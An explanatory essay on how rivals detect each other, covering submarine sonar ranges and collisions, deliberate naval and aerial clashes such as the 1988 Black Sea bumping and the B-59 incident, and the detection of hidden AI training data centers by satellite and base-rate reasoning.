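# Mutual detection between rivals and the risk of accidental conflict, from submarines to AI training runs

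## What does it mean for rivals to detect each other?

Mutual detection is the ability of two rivals to observe each other's military or technological activity. Navies listen for each other's submarines, governments photograph each other's missile fields from orbit, and some analysts have recently begun to watch for a rival's largest computing projects. A common intuition is that this keeps the peace, because rivals that can see each other won't be taken by surprise or blunder into a clash they didn't want.

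In a nuclear crisis, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), earlier and more accurate warning helps leaders tell a real attack from a false alarm. It also gives them longer to decide, so they are less likely to miscalculate and feel less pressure to fire their weapons before an enemy destroys them. Older warning systems had the further advantage of working from far outside the adversary's territory, in ways that the adversary mostly did not mind.

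Newer sensors may weaken the calming effect of detection. *Under The Nuclear Shadow*, by Younis, Hersman and colleagues, treats that effect as a long-held assumption that may no longer be true, partly because conventional and nuclear forces increasingly share the same sensors. A War on the Rocks article warns that closer surveillance could worsen a crisis through provocation, the entanglement of conventional and nuclear systems, and the complexity of the information. It also describes the opposite danger, seen in CSIS exercises, that decision-makers who fear escalation may not turn on sensors that could clear up a misunderstanding.

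### Detection and the steps after it

Military definitions of "detection" are narrow. NATO's 2013 glossary defines it as discovering by any means that something of possible military significance is present, and treats recognition and identification as separate terms. The US Defense Department's definition, reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Detection*, adds that in arms control, detection is only the first step toward establishing that someone has broken an agreement.

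Suppose a frigate is listening with passive sonar, which picks up a target's sound without emitting any. When the operator notices a faint, steady tone to the north-east, the frigate has only detected something. The equipment sorts sounds by frequency and bearing, as TWZ's *How Warships Hunt For Enemy Submarines From A Veteran Submariner* explains, and the operator uses these to try to classify the source, perhaps as a trawler's engine or a submarine's pump. Tracking means following the contact, here over the next half hour, to estimate where it is and where it is heading. Attribution means working out whose vessel it is and who is responsible for its being there.

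A crew may know that a submarine is nearby but not know its course, which makes the submarine hard to avoid. Or it may know the course but be wrong about which country the submarine belongs to. So the claim that two rivals "can detect each other" doesn't establish that either can track or identify the other.

### Equal detection and good detection

Detection between rivals is equal when each can detect the other about as well as it is detected. That leaves open how well.

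If two rivals can detect each other's forces well, neither can easily prepare an attack in secret, and their ships have a fair chance of avoiding each other. But each can also find what the other most needs to hide, such as the nuclear-powered submarines that carry nuclear missiles and depend on concealment to survive.

Suppose instead that neither rival can detect the other well. Their missile submarines are then safe from attack, but two submarines that cannot hear each other can collide, and some have. Each government also has to guess what the other is preparing, and a nervous government may overestimate it.

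Both cases count as equal detection, but they may carry opposite risks, so we learn little about the danger between two rivals from knowing that they are equally able to detect each other.

Detection can also be one-sided, with one rival seeing much better than the other. This happens on a small scale when a ship uses active sonar, which sends out a pulse and waits for the echo. According to TWZ, the target can hear the pulse from at least twice the distance at which the ship can pick up the echo, because the sound has to travel out and back. A submarine can therefore detect the ship first and slip away. One-sided detection may even prevent some collisions, since only one captain needs to see the other to steer clear, but it may also make the side that sees less more nervous.

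Besides the equality and quality of detection, it matters what the detector can do with what it finds. Hersman, Younis and colleagues single out information that makes a first move attractive, such as the precise location of missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. They also describe a government that fears attack and disperses its nuclear weapons so that more of them will survive. The other side detects the dispersal and takes it for preparation to strike.

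### Conflicts that neither side intended

An accidental confrontation is a clash that neither side intended, caused by a collision, an error or a misreading. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that the other side sees as more threatening than it was meant to be, and responds to accordingly. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 monograph by the research organization RAND for the US Air Force, makes a very similar distinction.

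On August 24, 1940, a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin bombing British cities in earnest. To prevent accidents like this, RAND proposes reliable equipment, well-trained crews, and clear rules about when to fire.

In Korea in late 1950, by contrast, UN forces deliberately kept going north after expelling the North Korean army from the South. Washington considered whether China might intervene and dismissed the idea. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realize that the Americans had missed the message. Historians long assumed that China intervened because UN forces approached the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but more recent work in Chinese records suggests that the trigger was their crossing of the 38th parallel, far to the south. Better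 tracking of the armies would not have shown Washington which advance would bring China in, because that depended on what Chinese leaders were thinking. RAND therefore holds that the remedy for inadvertent escalation is to make the adversary understand one's thresholds before trying to frighten it. This is harder than it sounds, because a government that explains which losses it could not bear also tells its rival what to target.

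Such episodes seldom end in war, according to *Wars are not accidents* (Lin-Greenberg, 2024), which finds few conflicts in history that broke out without policymakers' authorization. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and Washington chose not to retaliate. If this is right, there are few accidental wars for better detection to prevent, and its effect, good or bad, should appear mainly in lesser clashes and in how dangerous a crisis becomes. The risk of accidental war still matters where nuclear weapons are concerned, since even a rare failure could be catastrophic.

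Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears an attack. CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability* starts from the usual account, which goes back to the strategists Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling. For Brodie, stability requires each nation to believe it would lose more than it gained by striking first. Schelling argued that both sides have a reason to hurry if each could destroy the other only by striking first, but that neither gains by hurrying if both could do so no matter who starts.

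The difference depends on whether a state has a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate. A state without one faces what strategists call "use-or-lose" pressure, in which its leaders may think it safer in a crisis to fire than to wait. Brooks, a former American submarine commander, recounts the argument of some arms control advocates who have feared that effective hunting of missile submarines would create the same pressure at sea. This is a problem for the intuition about mutual detection, because the same sensors can provide both warning of an attack and the means to carry one out.

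### What an AI training run is

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. The computer repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. For the largest models, a training run uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion FLOP (5 × 10²⁶), which would take a 2024 iPad Pro some 400,000 years. Analysts count the hardware in H100-equivalents, each the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and Grok 4 used about 100,000. Epoch AI estimated that training computation for leading models was growing roughly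 fivefold a year. At that pace, the largest run two years after Grok 4 would use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or somewhat fewer if developers let their runs last longer.

Chips on this scale need a great deal of power and cooling. A modern rack of 72 AI chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes and ten times as much as a common rack in a data center built for other work. Rows of large cooling machines stand outside the buildings, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI concludes that such a site's location is hard to hide, but acknowledges that outsiders often do not know who is using the computers inside. The building is therefore fairly easy to detect and classify, while the activity inside it is much harder to detect and classify.

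A state might want to know what AI a rival is training because it believes that a sufficiently capable model would bring military or economic advantage, and fears falling behind. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Michael Kuiken, a member of the congressional commission on US–China relations, as saying that he assumes China's "best is behind the curtain" and that Americans should always assume so. The commission had already urged Congress to fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that at least matches humans across all cognitive domains. Kuiken's assumption is natural for someone who cannot see what a rival is building, but if both governments make it, each will race to match capabilities that the other may not have. Some strategists propose that states threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects, which would make the consequences of misjudging those projects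 worse.

In July 2025 the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP published a report listing the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centers (The Washington Times, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite imagery as one of several tools for monitoring future agreements on AI.

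### False alarms and missed detections

A catalogue of known sites leaves out hidden facilities, which matter most to a suspicious rival. These are data centers that their owners have not declared and try to conceal from rivals. A monitor has to distinguish them from many warehouses, factories and ordinary data centers. It can raise a false alarm, by reporting an activity that is not taking place, or make a missed detection, by failing to notice one that is.

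Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country has 2,000 candidate sites and that 2 of them are hidden facilities. The monitor catches 95% of hidden facilities and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent sites. On average it will produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden facilities | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Innocent sites | 20.0 | 1,978.0 | 1,998 |
| All sites | 21.9 | 1,978.1 | 2,000 |

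About 22 sites carry a flag, and only 1.9 of those flags, or roughly 9%, are right. This surprises most people, who expect a monitor with a 95% catch rate to be right about 95% of the time. But the catch rate describes what happens to hidden facilities, and what the analyst wants to know is the chance that a flagged site is one. That chance depends heavily on how rare hidden facilities are. If *p* is the share of sites that are hidden facilities, *c* the catch rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, then

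chance that a flag is right = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If only one site in a thousand is guilty, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. For half the flags to be right, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one in a thousand innocent sites.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If the analyst rechecks all 22 flagged sites using another method with the same error rates, and keeps only those flagged twice, about 2 sites remain, and about 90% of those flags are right. However, the chance of missing at least one of the two hidden facilities rises from about 10% to about 18%. Independent methods are also hard to find. An aluminum smelter that looks like a data center on a thermal image, because it uses a huge amount of power and gives off heat, will also look like one in the electricity records.

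Governments have acted on worse evidence than a 9% flag. On the night of August 4, 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin spent hours defending themselves against North Vietnamese boat attacks that, as RAND notes, never took place. One of the destroyers had really been attacked two days before, so its crew had reason to expect another attack. The United States ordered air strikes in response, and within days Congress authorized the president to use force in Vietnam.

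Even if the country in the example had no hidden facilities, the same monitor would falsely flag about 20 of its 2,000 sites. Its government would then have to persuade a suspicious adversary that all 20 were innocent, perhaps by opening them to people it would rather keep out.

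## Why do submarines that are hunting or hiding collide?

Submerged submarines collide mostly because their crews find each other by listening, and a modern submarine can be so quiet that another crew hears it only within a few hundred meters, if at all. Active sonar would give away a crew's own position, so missile submarines (SSBNs) on patrol and attack submarines (SSNs) on spying missions usually don't use it.

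Some of these collisions are the clearest examples we have of two navies being equally bad at detecting each other. In others, one crew had heard the other submarine and was deliberately following it.

### How a crew hears another submarine

The pumps, gears and engines inside a submarine vibrate, and the hull passes the vibration into the water as sound. Machinery that turns at a steady rate makes a steady tone. In *Can Russian Strategic Submarines Survive at Sea?* (1994), the Russian physicist Eugene Miasnikov considers these tones the most important clue to a submarine's presence, because they remain when the submarine slows down and its propeller goes quiet.

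The sound weakens as it spreads, and reaches the listening submarine mixed with the noise of wind, waves and distant ships. An array of underwater microphones, mounted on the hull or on a long cable towed behind, picks it up. A computer adjusts the timing of the microphones' signals and adds them, so that sound from one direction builds up while random noise mostly does not. It then splits the result into narrow frequency bands and totals the sound in each over some seconds or minutes. If one band stays louder than expected, the operator sees this on a screen and decides whether to report a contact.

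The passive sonar equation shows how far away the target can be:

TL = SL − NL + AG − DT

- SL, the source level, is the loudness of the target measured one meter away.
- NL, the noise level, is the background noise at the listener.
- AG, the array gain, is the improvement that comes from using many microphones instead of one.
- DT, the detection threshold, is how strong the signal must be, compared with the noise, before the operator will report a contact.
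- TL, the transmission loss, is how much the sound weakens on the way. The equation gives the largest loss at which the operator can still detect the target.

All five are in decibels, a logarithmic unit. Every increase of 10 decibels multiplies a sound's intensity by ten, so an increase of 20 decibels multiplies it by a hundred.

Setting the detection threshold means accepting either more false alarms or more missed detections. Miasnikov assumes a threshold that detects a submarine about three times in four and gives a false alarm once in ten thousand. By his formula, raising the detection rate from 60% to 90% without more false alarms requires a signal only about 1 decibel stronger, which shortens the detection range by roughly a tenth. Listening ten times as long has a larger effect, lowering the required signal by 5 decibels, but by then the target may have moved or the water changed.

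### What quieting does to the range

Suppose that an attack submarine is listening in the deep ocean in very good conditions, with a noise level of 55 decibels, an array gain of 12 and a threshold of −14. The threshold is negative because long listening can pick out a tone that is weaker than the noise. Miasnikov takes off another 5 decibels because no crew knows the water around it perfectly. His model of a "quiet" submarine has a source level of 120 decibels, so the largest tolerable loss is

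120 − 55 + 12 + 14 − 5 = 86 decibels.

For his "very quiet" submarine, which has a source level of 100, it is 66 decibels.

Near its source, sound spreads as a sphere, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. The loss in decibels is 20 log *r*, where *r* is the distance in meters and the logarithm is to base 10. A loss of 86 decibels therefore corresponds to about 20 kilometers, and a loss of 66 decibels to about 2 kilometers. Making the submarine 20 decibels quieter cuts the range at which others can hear it to a tenth.

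Real seas are less regular than this. In deep water, layers of different temperature and pressure bend sound and refocus it every 55 to 65 kilometers, so a crew may hear a submarine at that distance but not at half of it. In shallow water, sound reflects off the surface and the bottom and may weaken more slowly, but wind noise is typically 10 to 15 decibels higher, and a long towed array is awkward to use. Miasnikov calculates that a hull-mounted sonar in shallow water would detect a "very quiet" submarine at no more than 400 to 500 meters, even in the best conditions.

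Engineers have reduced noise by much more than 20 decibels. According to sources whom Miasnikov calls informed, cutting gear teeth to within a hundredth of a millimeter instead of a tenth lowered a submarine's noise by 30 to 40 decibels. If sound spreads as a sphere, that alone would shorten the detection range by a factor of 30 to 100.

During the Cold War the United States also listened through microphones on the sea floor. According to DOSITS's *How is sound used to find submarines?*, this network could reportedly locate a Soviet missile submarine to within 93 kilometers in the early 1980s, but by the end of the decade it had become much worse at tracking Soviet nuclear submarines over long distances. Even at its best, the network could help an admiral learn that a submarine had left port, but it was not precise enough to help a captain steer around one.

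### The room a hunter needs

Covert trailing means following a submarine closely enough to hear it while staying far enough away not to be heard. Let *R*ₕ be the distance at which the hunter can hear its quarry, and *R*q the distance at which the quarry can hear the hunter. The hunter has to keep at a distance *d* such that

*R*q < *d* < *R*ₕ.

The sonar equation applies to both boats. Since they are in the same water, the noise level is about the same for each and drops out when we subtract one equation from the other. What remains is the hunter's advantage, *A*, in decibels. This is the amount by which the hunter is the quieter boat, plus the amount by which its array and signal processing are better. If sound spreads as a sphere,

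*R*ₕ / *R*q = 10^(*A*/20).

When *A* is zero, the two ranges are equal and no distance satisfies the condition. Suppose that the hunter starts with an advantage of 20 decibels and can hear its quarry at 20 kilometers:

| | Hunter hears quarry within | Quarry hears hunter within | Room for trailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 km | 2 km | 18 km |
| Quarry becomes 20 decibels quieter | 2 km | 2 km | none |
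| Both become 20 decibels quieter | 2 km | 0.2 km | 1.8 km |

In the second row, the two submarines detect each other equally well, so the hunter cannot trail covertly. In the third, the hunter keeps its full advantage, but poor detection leaves it only a tenth of the room it had before to follow undetected. That makes covert trailing difficult even for a navy that is well ahead.

In an appendix on tracking in *The Future of Russia's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, Miasnikov explains that a hunter needs more room than the formula suggests, because it must also stay further away than its own error in judging the distance, or it may run into the boat it is following. He estimates that once the detection range falls below 5 kilometers, only 1 to 2 kilometers of usable room remain. When the range averages 5 kilometers, changes in the water can shift it between 2 or 3 kilometers and 8 or 9, and the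 hunter would have to keep adjusting for weeks. He concludes that continuous trailing that is both secret and safe requires a detection range of at least 10 kilometers.

Short detection ranges also leave little time to turn away. Two submarines approaching head-on at a slow 5 knots each close the distance by about 5 meters every second. If they hear each other at 20 kilometers, they have more than an hour to turn. At 2 kilometers they have under seven minutes, and at 200 meters they have 40 seconds. Miasnikov's calculations assume that the sonar needs 100 seconds to build up a signal, during which the boats would close 500 meters. A crew can choose to listen for only 10 seconds at a time, but he estimates that this shortens a 10-kilometer detection range to 6 kilometers.

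Trailing was practical while Soviet submarines were noisy. Gruner and Payne, a former submarine commander and an aeronautical engineer, list close encounters involving American submarines, including the Lapon, which followed a Soviet missile submarine for 40 days in 1969. The next year a Soviet submarine rammed the Tautog, which had been shadowing it. The American crew knew the other boat was there, but the Soviet crew presumably had not detected the Tautog. A captain with this advantage may come close on purpose, but he cannot know when the other boat will turn.

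### Two collisions near Russian bases

On February 11, 1992, a Russian Sierra-class attack submarine hit the American attack submarine Baton Rouge from below off Murmansk, near the largest base of Russia's Northern Fleet. American officials said the Baton Rouge was at periscope depth, just beneath the surface, and the Russian submarine was coming up. Both submarines were slightly damaged, and nobody was hurt. The US Navy said its submarine was more than 12 miles from shore, in international waters, but Russia draws its boundary differently and considered the site part of its own waters.

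They did not say why the submarines were so close together. A Russian newspaper described a game of cat and mouse, which would mean at least one crew had been following the other. Miasnikov (1993), in *Submarine Collision off Murmansk*, argues that neither crew heard the other. The water there is only 100 to 200 meters deep, and the Baton Rouge's towed array with its cable was over a kilometer long, so he thinks the crew almost certainly relied on its hull sonar. He estimates that even in nearly ideal conditions, this sonar could have detected the Sierra from only a couple of hundred meters away. It also could not detect anything in a cone behind the boat, where the Sierra probably came from.

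The Russian crew was no better able to detect the other submarine. According to Miasnikov's Russian sources, safety rules required a submarine to loop around every hour and whenever it changed depth, so that its sonar could cover the water behind it. He reasons that if the Sierra had used active sonar, the Americans would have heard it from several kilometers away and moved. He also doubts that Russian coastal defenses knew about the Baton Rouge, since a seabed listening system might have detected it from only 1 to 5 kilometers away in a calm sea.

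Miasnikov's account seems to me the more likely of the two, though it's based on a calculation, and both navies keep their submarines' noise levels secret. Much depends on how quiet the Sierra was. By his later figures, a hull sonar in shallow water might hear a "quiet" submarine at 1 to 3 kilometers, several times farther than a "very quiet" one. A crew could perhaps follow a submarine briefly at that distance, though he thinks it's too close for a long trail.

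The second collision was more serious. On March 20, 1993, the American attack submarine Grayling struck the Novomoskovsk, a Russian Delta IV missile submarine, in the Barents Sea. Miasnikov, in *Preventing Submarine Collisions*, reports very heavy damage to the forward part of the Russian hull and considerable damage to the Grayling's bow. He believes that if the boats had met ten to twenty seconds later, the blow could have crushed one or more missile compartments and might have sunk both submarines.

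Miasnikov wrote in 1994 that in the Grayling collision, too, neither crew appears to have heard the other. But he also uses the collisions of these years as evidence that trailing quiet submarines has become very dangerous. These claims can both be true. An attack submarine may detect a quiet boat, follow it for a while and then lose it. If its crew keeps searching, they are close to a submarine they can't hear, whose crew may never have heard them. If the two then collide, neither crew will have heard the other just beforehand, but the hunter will be there because of the earlier detection. Miasnikov doesn't say what the Grayling's crew knew in the hour before the collision, so his account doesn't show whether this is what happened.

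### Two allies in the Atlantic

Trailing cannot easily explain the 2009 collision between the British submarine Vanguard and the French submarine Le Triomphant, because both carried nuclear missiles and were trying to avoid all other vessels. The Independent reported that they struck each other in rough weather in the mid-Atlantic on the night of February 3. The British naval chief said that the submarines had been moving slowly. Neither country reported injuries or any release of radiation.

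On February 6 France announced that one of its submarines had hit a submerged object, perhaps a shipping container. The British and French governments confirmed the collision only after British newspapers had reported it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nuclear subs collided in Atlantic this month* (2009). The U.S. Naval Institute's blog post *RE* (2009) relays a report that the French navy did not know what its submarine had hit until it exchanged information with the British. If so, the French crew failed to recognize another submarine even after running into it. StrategyPage's *Why Boomers Collide* (2009) claims instead that France lied about the container and later admitted it.

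The French defense minister, Hervé Morin, denied that either country hunted the other's submarines. According to SHINE, a Chinese news site, he said the boats were undetectable and made "less noise than a shrimp". Naval Technology reported that a British spokesman had suggested the equipment for hiding them was too effective. It described the accident as surprising because both boats had sonar that could locate ships 100 kilometers away, but ships are much louder than submarines. If sound spreads spherically, a crew can hear a target that is 40 decibels louder from a hundred times as far away, so sonar that finds a freighter at 100 kilometers might find a very quiet submarine at only one.

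A Royal Navy whistleblower instead blamed poor seamanship and faulty equipment aboard the Vanguard, according to The National Interest's *Commander! We Hit a Missile Submarine*, but this is one man's account. In *When SSBNs Collide* (2009), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis doubted that two submarines had met by chance in so large an ocean, though he admitted he had no better hypothesis.

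The risk of a collision depends more on the area the submarines share than on the size of the Atlantic. Both navies wanted deep water within missile range of the same targets and not too far from their bases, and StrategyPage says that their patrol areas overlapped. If two submarines wander at random, the chance that they meet is inversely proportional to the area they share, so two confined to a hundredth of an ocean are a hundred times as likely to collide as two that roam all of it.

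This suggests that the patrol areas were at fault, not the sonar, as Hydro International's *The Prevention of Mutual Interference Within the Subsea Littoral* argues. Allied navies tell a submarine operating authority in advance where their boats will be, and the authority reroutes any that might meet. This is a little like air traffic control, except that the authority relies on plans filed beforehand and does not track the boats as they move. France had left NATO's military structure in 1966 and took no part in this system. The magazine accepts that the boats' silence and bad luck contributed, but calls the root of the problem procedural.

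I don't think France's absence from NATO can be the whole explanation. SpaceWar's *Nuclear subs didn't know they'd hit each other* reports that French officials told the news agency AFP that France coordinated the patrol areas of its attack submarines with its allies, but not those of its missile submarines. Ploughshares' *Secrecy may have caused nuclear-sub collision* summarizes a report in Time magazine that Britain and the United States, both NATO members, hide the positions of their missile submarines from allies, as France does. So even if France had belonged to every NATO body, it might still not have known where the Vanguard was.

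The collision would not have happened if the two navies had agreed to use separate patrol areas, or if either crew had heard the other submarine in time. Both failures were necessary, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. The risks of fixing them differ. Sonar that could reliably find the Vanguard would prevent collisions, but in an enemy's hands it would also threaten the submarine's survival in war. Separate patrol areas would prevent collisions without making either submarine easier to detect.

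### The encounters nobody reports

Miasnikov counts about a dozen publicly known collisions between American and Russian submarines since the mid-1960s. That number is uncertain, in part because of a Soviet missile submarine that sank off Bermuda in 1986 after an explosion. He says some evidence points to a collision, but nobody has proved it.

We can't say how dangerous these operations are without knowing how many encounters ended safely, and navies keep that secret. Miasnikov's sources in the Russian navy said that in ordinary times one or two American or British submarines were off Murmansk, one to three off Kamchatka and one off Vladivostok. That would be three to six submarines at a time, or very roughly 1,100 to 2,200 days of submarine operations a year. We don't know how often they came within a few hundred meters of a Russian submarine, and the navies themselves don't know about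 encounters in which neither crew heard the other. The War Zone's *Why Multi-Billion Dollar Nuclear Submarines Still Run Into Things Underwater* (2021) quotes Aaron Amick, an American sonar operator for twenty years, as saying that two submarines in noisy water may pass very close without either hearing the other.

The secrecy also covers near misses. After a submerged British submarine nearly collided with a passenger ferry, a report recommended that the Royal Navy commission an independent review of its safety measures. When journalists asked whether the review had taken place, the navy replied that it constantly reviewed its training, according to The Ferret's *Royal Navy silent on nuclear submarine crashes*.

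Nobody outside the navies can compute a collision rate or test whether equal detection raises or lowers it. The collisions of 1992 and 1993 happened within fourteen months of each other, after the Cold War, when Russia was sending out far fewer submarines than before. Miasnikov thinks that fewer patrols made collisions less likely while quieter boats made them more likely, but two accidents are too few to show which effect was larger.

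### Keeping submarines apart

Countries with submarines to hide don't welcome better sonar, so most proposals try to keep the boats apart instead. After the 2009 collision, Morin suggested that Britain and France might think about their patrol areas. The idea goes back at least to 1987, when his predecessor André Giraud announced a joint study of the two countries' nuclear forces but said that coordinating submarine patrols remained complicated because Britain's boats belonged to NATO's military structure (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1987). French defense officials said in 2009 that closer cooperation would be extremely sensitive because the boats' movements are national secrets.

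According to Hydro International, the two navies could have avoided the collision without revealing operational details. That is probably right if the areas are large. Britain and France could, for example, divide a shared patrol area in two and swap halves at irregular intervals. Each would know only that the other's submarine was somewhere in the other half. But anyone who stole the schedule would have half as much ocean to search, and a finer division would narrow the search further. Two allies may accept this risk, but a rival that wants to hunt the submarine could use the schedule to find it.

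In the early 1990s, Russia proposed an agreement to set up "zones of safety and confidence" in the waters near its bases. The draft did not ban foreign submarines from these zones, but each side would notify the other before sending submarines into them. It also included rules of the road for submarines. Miasnikov has suggested going further by prohibiting covert hunting near naval bases and where missile submarines patrol, and has also suggested amending the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between Washington and Moscow. If the two countries could not agree on a treaty, he would accept parallel statements by their presidents.

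According to Miasnikov, the US Navy kept rejecting the Russian proposal. The Navy did not discuss its submarines' tasks in public, so accounts of its reasons come mostly from its critics. One reason was probably secrecy. American submarines had reportedly been sent near the Soviet coast to photograph the undersides of ships, tap communication cables and record the sounds of individual submarines, and a navy cannot carry out such missions if it announces them in advance. American school debaters raised another reason in questions to Miasnikov in the late 1990s, saying that some naval officials believed crews had to practice on real Russian submarines to keep their skills. He conceded that these skills would be hard to maintain without trailing, but answered that the United States deters an attack with its own missile submarines, not by following Russia's.

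He would let the US Navy keep looking for submarines near Russia's bases and patrol areas, but only with forces that operate openly, such as surface ships, aircraft and helicopters. He argues that the only reason to send another submarine is to hunt secretly.

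## Why do ships and aircraft in plain sight of each other still clash?

When rival surface ships or aircraft collide, it is rarely because their crews failed to notice each other. They have radar, radios and lookouts, and when a rival's ship comes near, a navy often sends one of its own to follow it. Their encounters are a good test of whether seeing a rival clearly is enough to avoid a clash. In several of the best-known cases, each crew knew who the other was, and one had come close on purpose.

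### The Black Sea bumping

On February 10, 1988, the American cruiser Yorktown and destroyer Caron entered the Black Sea. Three Soviet vessels and Soviet reconnaissance aircraft shadowed them from the time they left the Turkish Straits, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988). Two days later the American ships entered Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. They claimed innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to cross a country's territorial waters if it does nothing to threaten that country.

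*Diplomacy at Sea* (Aceves, 1993) reproduces the reports the two American ships sent afterwards. A Soviet frigate warned the Caron by radio that Soviet ships had orders to prevent a violation of their waters, if necessary by striking the Caron. The Caron replied that it was in innocent passage. Sixteen minutes later, another Soviet frigate scraped the Caron's side. The first frigate then came within fifty feet of the Yorktown and turned and hit it, losing an anchor and damaging two missile canisters. Its crew threatened to strike again, but the Yorktown kept going and left Soviet waters about 80 minutes later.

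The Soviet ships came close to apply pressure. The CIA thought that Soviet political leaders had almost certainly approved the challenge, and that they may have expected minor collisions to look firm but measured. Soviet officers later said that nobody had thought of using weapons, and they remembered American sailors smiling and taking photographs on deck. Seeing each other clearly may have helped crews on both sides stay calm, but it could not prevent the collision because the Soviet crews had decided to collide.

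Watching the ships also could not reveal why they had come. Washington said it was upholding a legal right, and Moscow accused it of spying. Both may have been correct, since unnamed Pentagon officials admitted that one purpose was to collect intelligence on Soviet defenses. The two governments even had different versions of the law. The English text of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a coastal state confine foreign ships to particular lanes when the safety of navigation requires it. The Russian text can be read as allowing this whenever the state thinks it necessary. Soviet rules confined foreign warships to designated routes, none of which were in the Black Sea.

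In September 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a common interpretation of the rules on innocent passage, confirming that warships needed neither to give notice nor to get permission. Washington then told Moscow that it had no reason to keep asserting the right in Soviet waters, and according to Aceves, American warships made no further incursions there. Settling the legal dispute ended these encounters, although neither navy's ability to detect the other had changed.

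Clashes resumed after Russia's seizure of Crimea created a new dispute. *Controversial Innocent Passages in the Black Sea, 1982*, a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, compares the American passages of 1986 and 1988 with those of the British warships Dragon in 2020 and Defender in 2021 and finds a similar pattern of escalation.

### Pressure that ends in an accident

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft about seventy miles off the island of Hainan. Pedrozo (2012) recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that the Chinese pilot ejected and was lost at sea. The American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for eleven days.

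Both crews knew the other aircraft was there. The Americans said the fighter had made very close passes before hitting the EP-3, while Beijing said the EP-3 had veered suddenly into the fighter. On either account, the fighter was flying so close that a small mistake could be fatal. The collision was probably accidental, but it grew out of deliberate pressure.

China objected to the flight itself because the EP-3 was in its exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea beyond territorial waters where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. China considered military surveillance there a threat, while the United States considered it lawful. Nine days earlier, a Chinese frigate had ordered an American survey ship, the Bowditch, to leave the zone. Better radar would only have helped China intercept such ships and aircraft sooner.

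In March 2009, five Chinese vessels harassed the Impeccable, an American surveillance ship that was towing a long sonar array for detecting submarines. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag the array's cable. When that failed, they stopped in front of the Impeccable and forced it to make an emergency stop. A rival that depends on hiding its submarines may treat an attempt to detect them as a provocation, even if the searcher is in full view and doesn't fire.

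A collision on August 11, 2025, near Scarborough Shoal in the South China Sea, shows how little visibility helps once crews start maneuvering aggressively. A Chinese coast guard ship was chasing a Philippine one at high speed when it ran into a Chinese navy destroyer that was also taking part. The Philippine Coast Guard released video of the crash, which badly damaged the Chinese coast guard ship's bow. The two Chinese crews were pressing the Philippine ship on purpose, but they hit each other by accident, even though they worked for the same government and were in plain view of each other in daylight.

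### A submarine that could not read the signal

During the Cuban missile crisis, the danger came from a signal that the Americans thought was harmless. The United States was blockading Cuba, and its navy wanted nearby Soviet submarines to surface and identify themselves. On October 23, 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the navy to signal them with practice depth charges about the size of hand grenades (Burr and Blanton, 2002, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*). President Kennedy worried that if a submarine refused to surface, the first thing the Americans attacked might be a Russian submarine, according to a National Security Archive chronology.

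Washington sent Moscow a message explaining the procedure. American forces would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, after which a submarine should surface heading east. The Soviet submarine commanders later told interviewers that they never received the message, according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington.

On October 27, American ships and aircraft found the submarine B-59 and dropped the charges. The crew had detected the Americans too: Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the sonar operators counted 14 surface ships and that he plotted their movements on a map. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he compares the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were nearly flat, most compartments were at 45 to 50°C, and the captain,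 Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. Forty years later, one of the American officers who hunted the B-59 acknowledged that the charges might have sounded very different inside the submarine.

The Americans did not know that the B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky ordered his men to prepare it while the submarine was still underwater, shouting that war might already have broken out above them. He then talked to two other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface instead.

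According to a later account from the National Security Archive (2022), the worst moment came after the submarine surfaced that night. American aircraft flew low overhead, shone searchlights and fired their cannons past the hull. Savitsky took this for an attack and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signaling, and called him back. Much of this comes from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine.

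American deck logs from the time record the pursuit, the practice depth charges and the surfacing, but the evidence for the torpedo order comes from recollections that became public from 1995 onward. Burr and Blanton report that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky had given the order. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 does not mention it, but this is weak evidence against the story because they had reason to conceal it.

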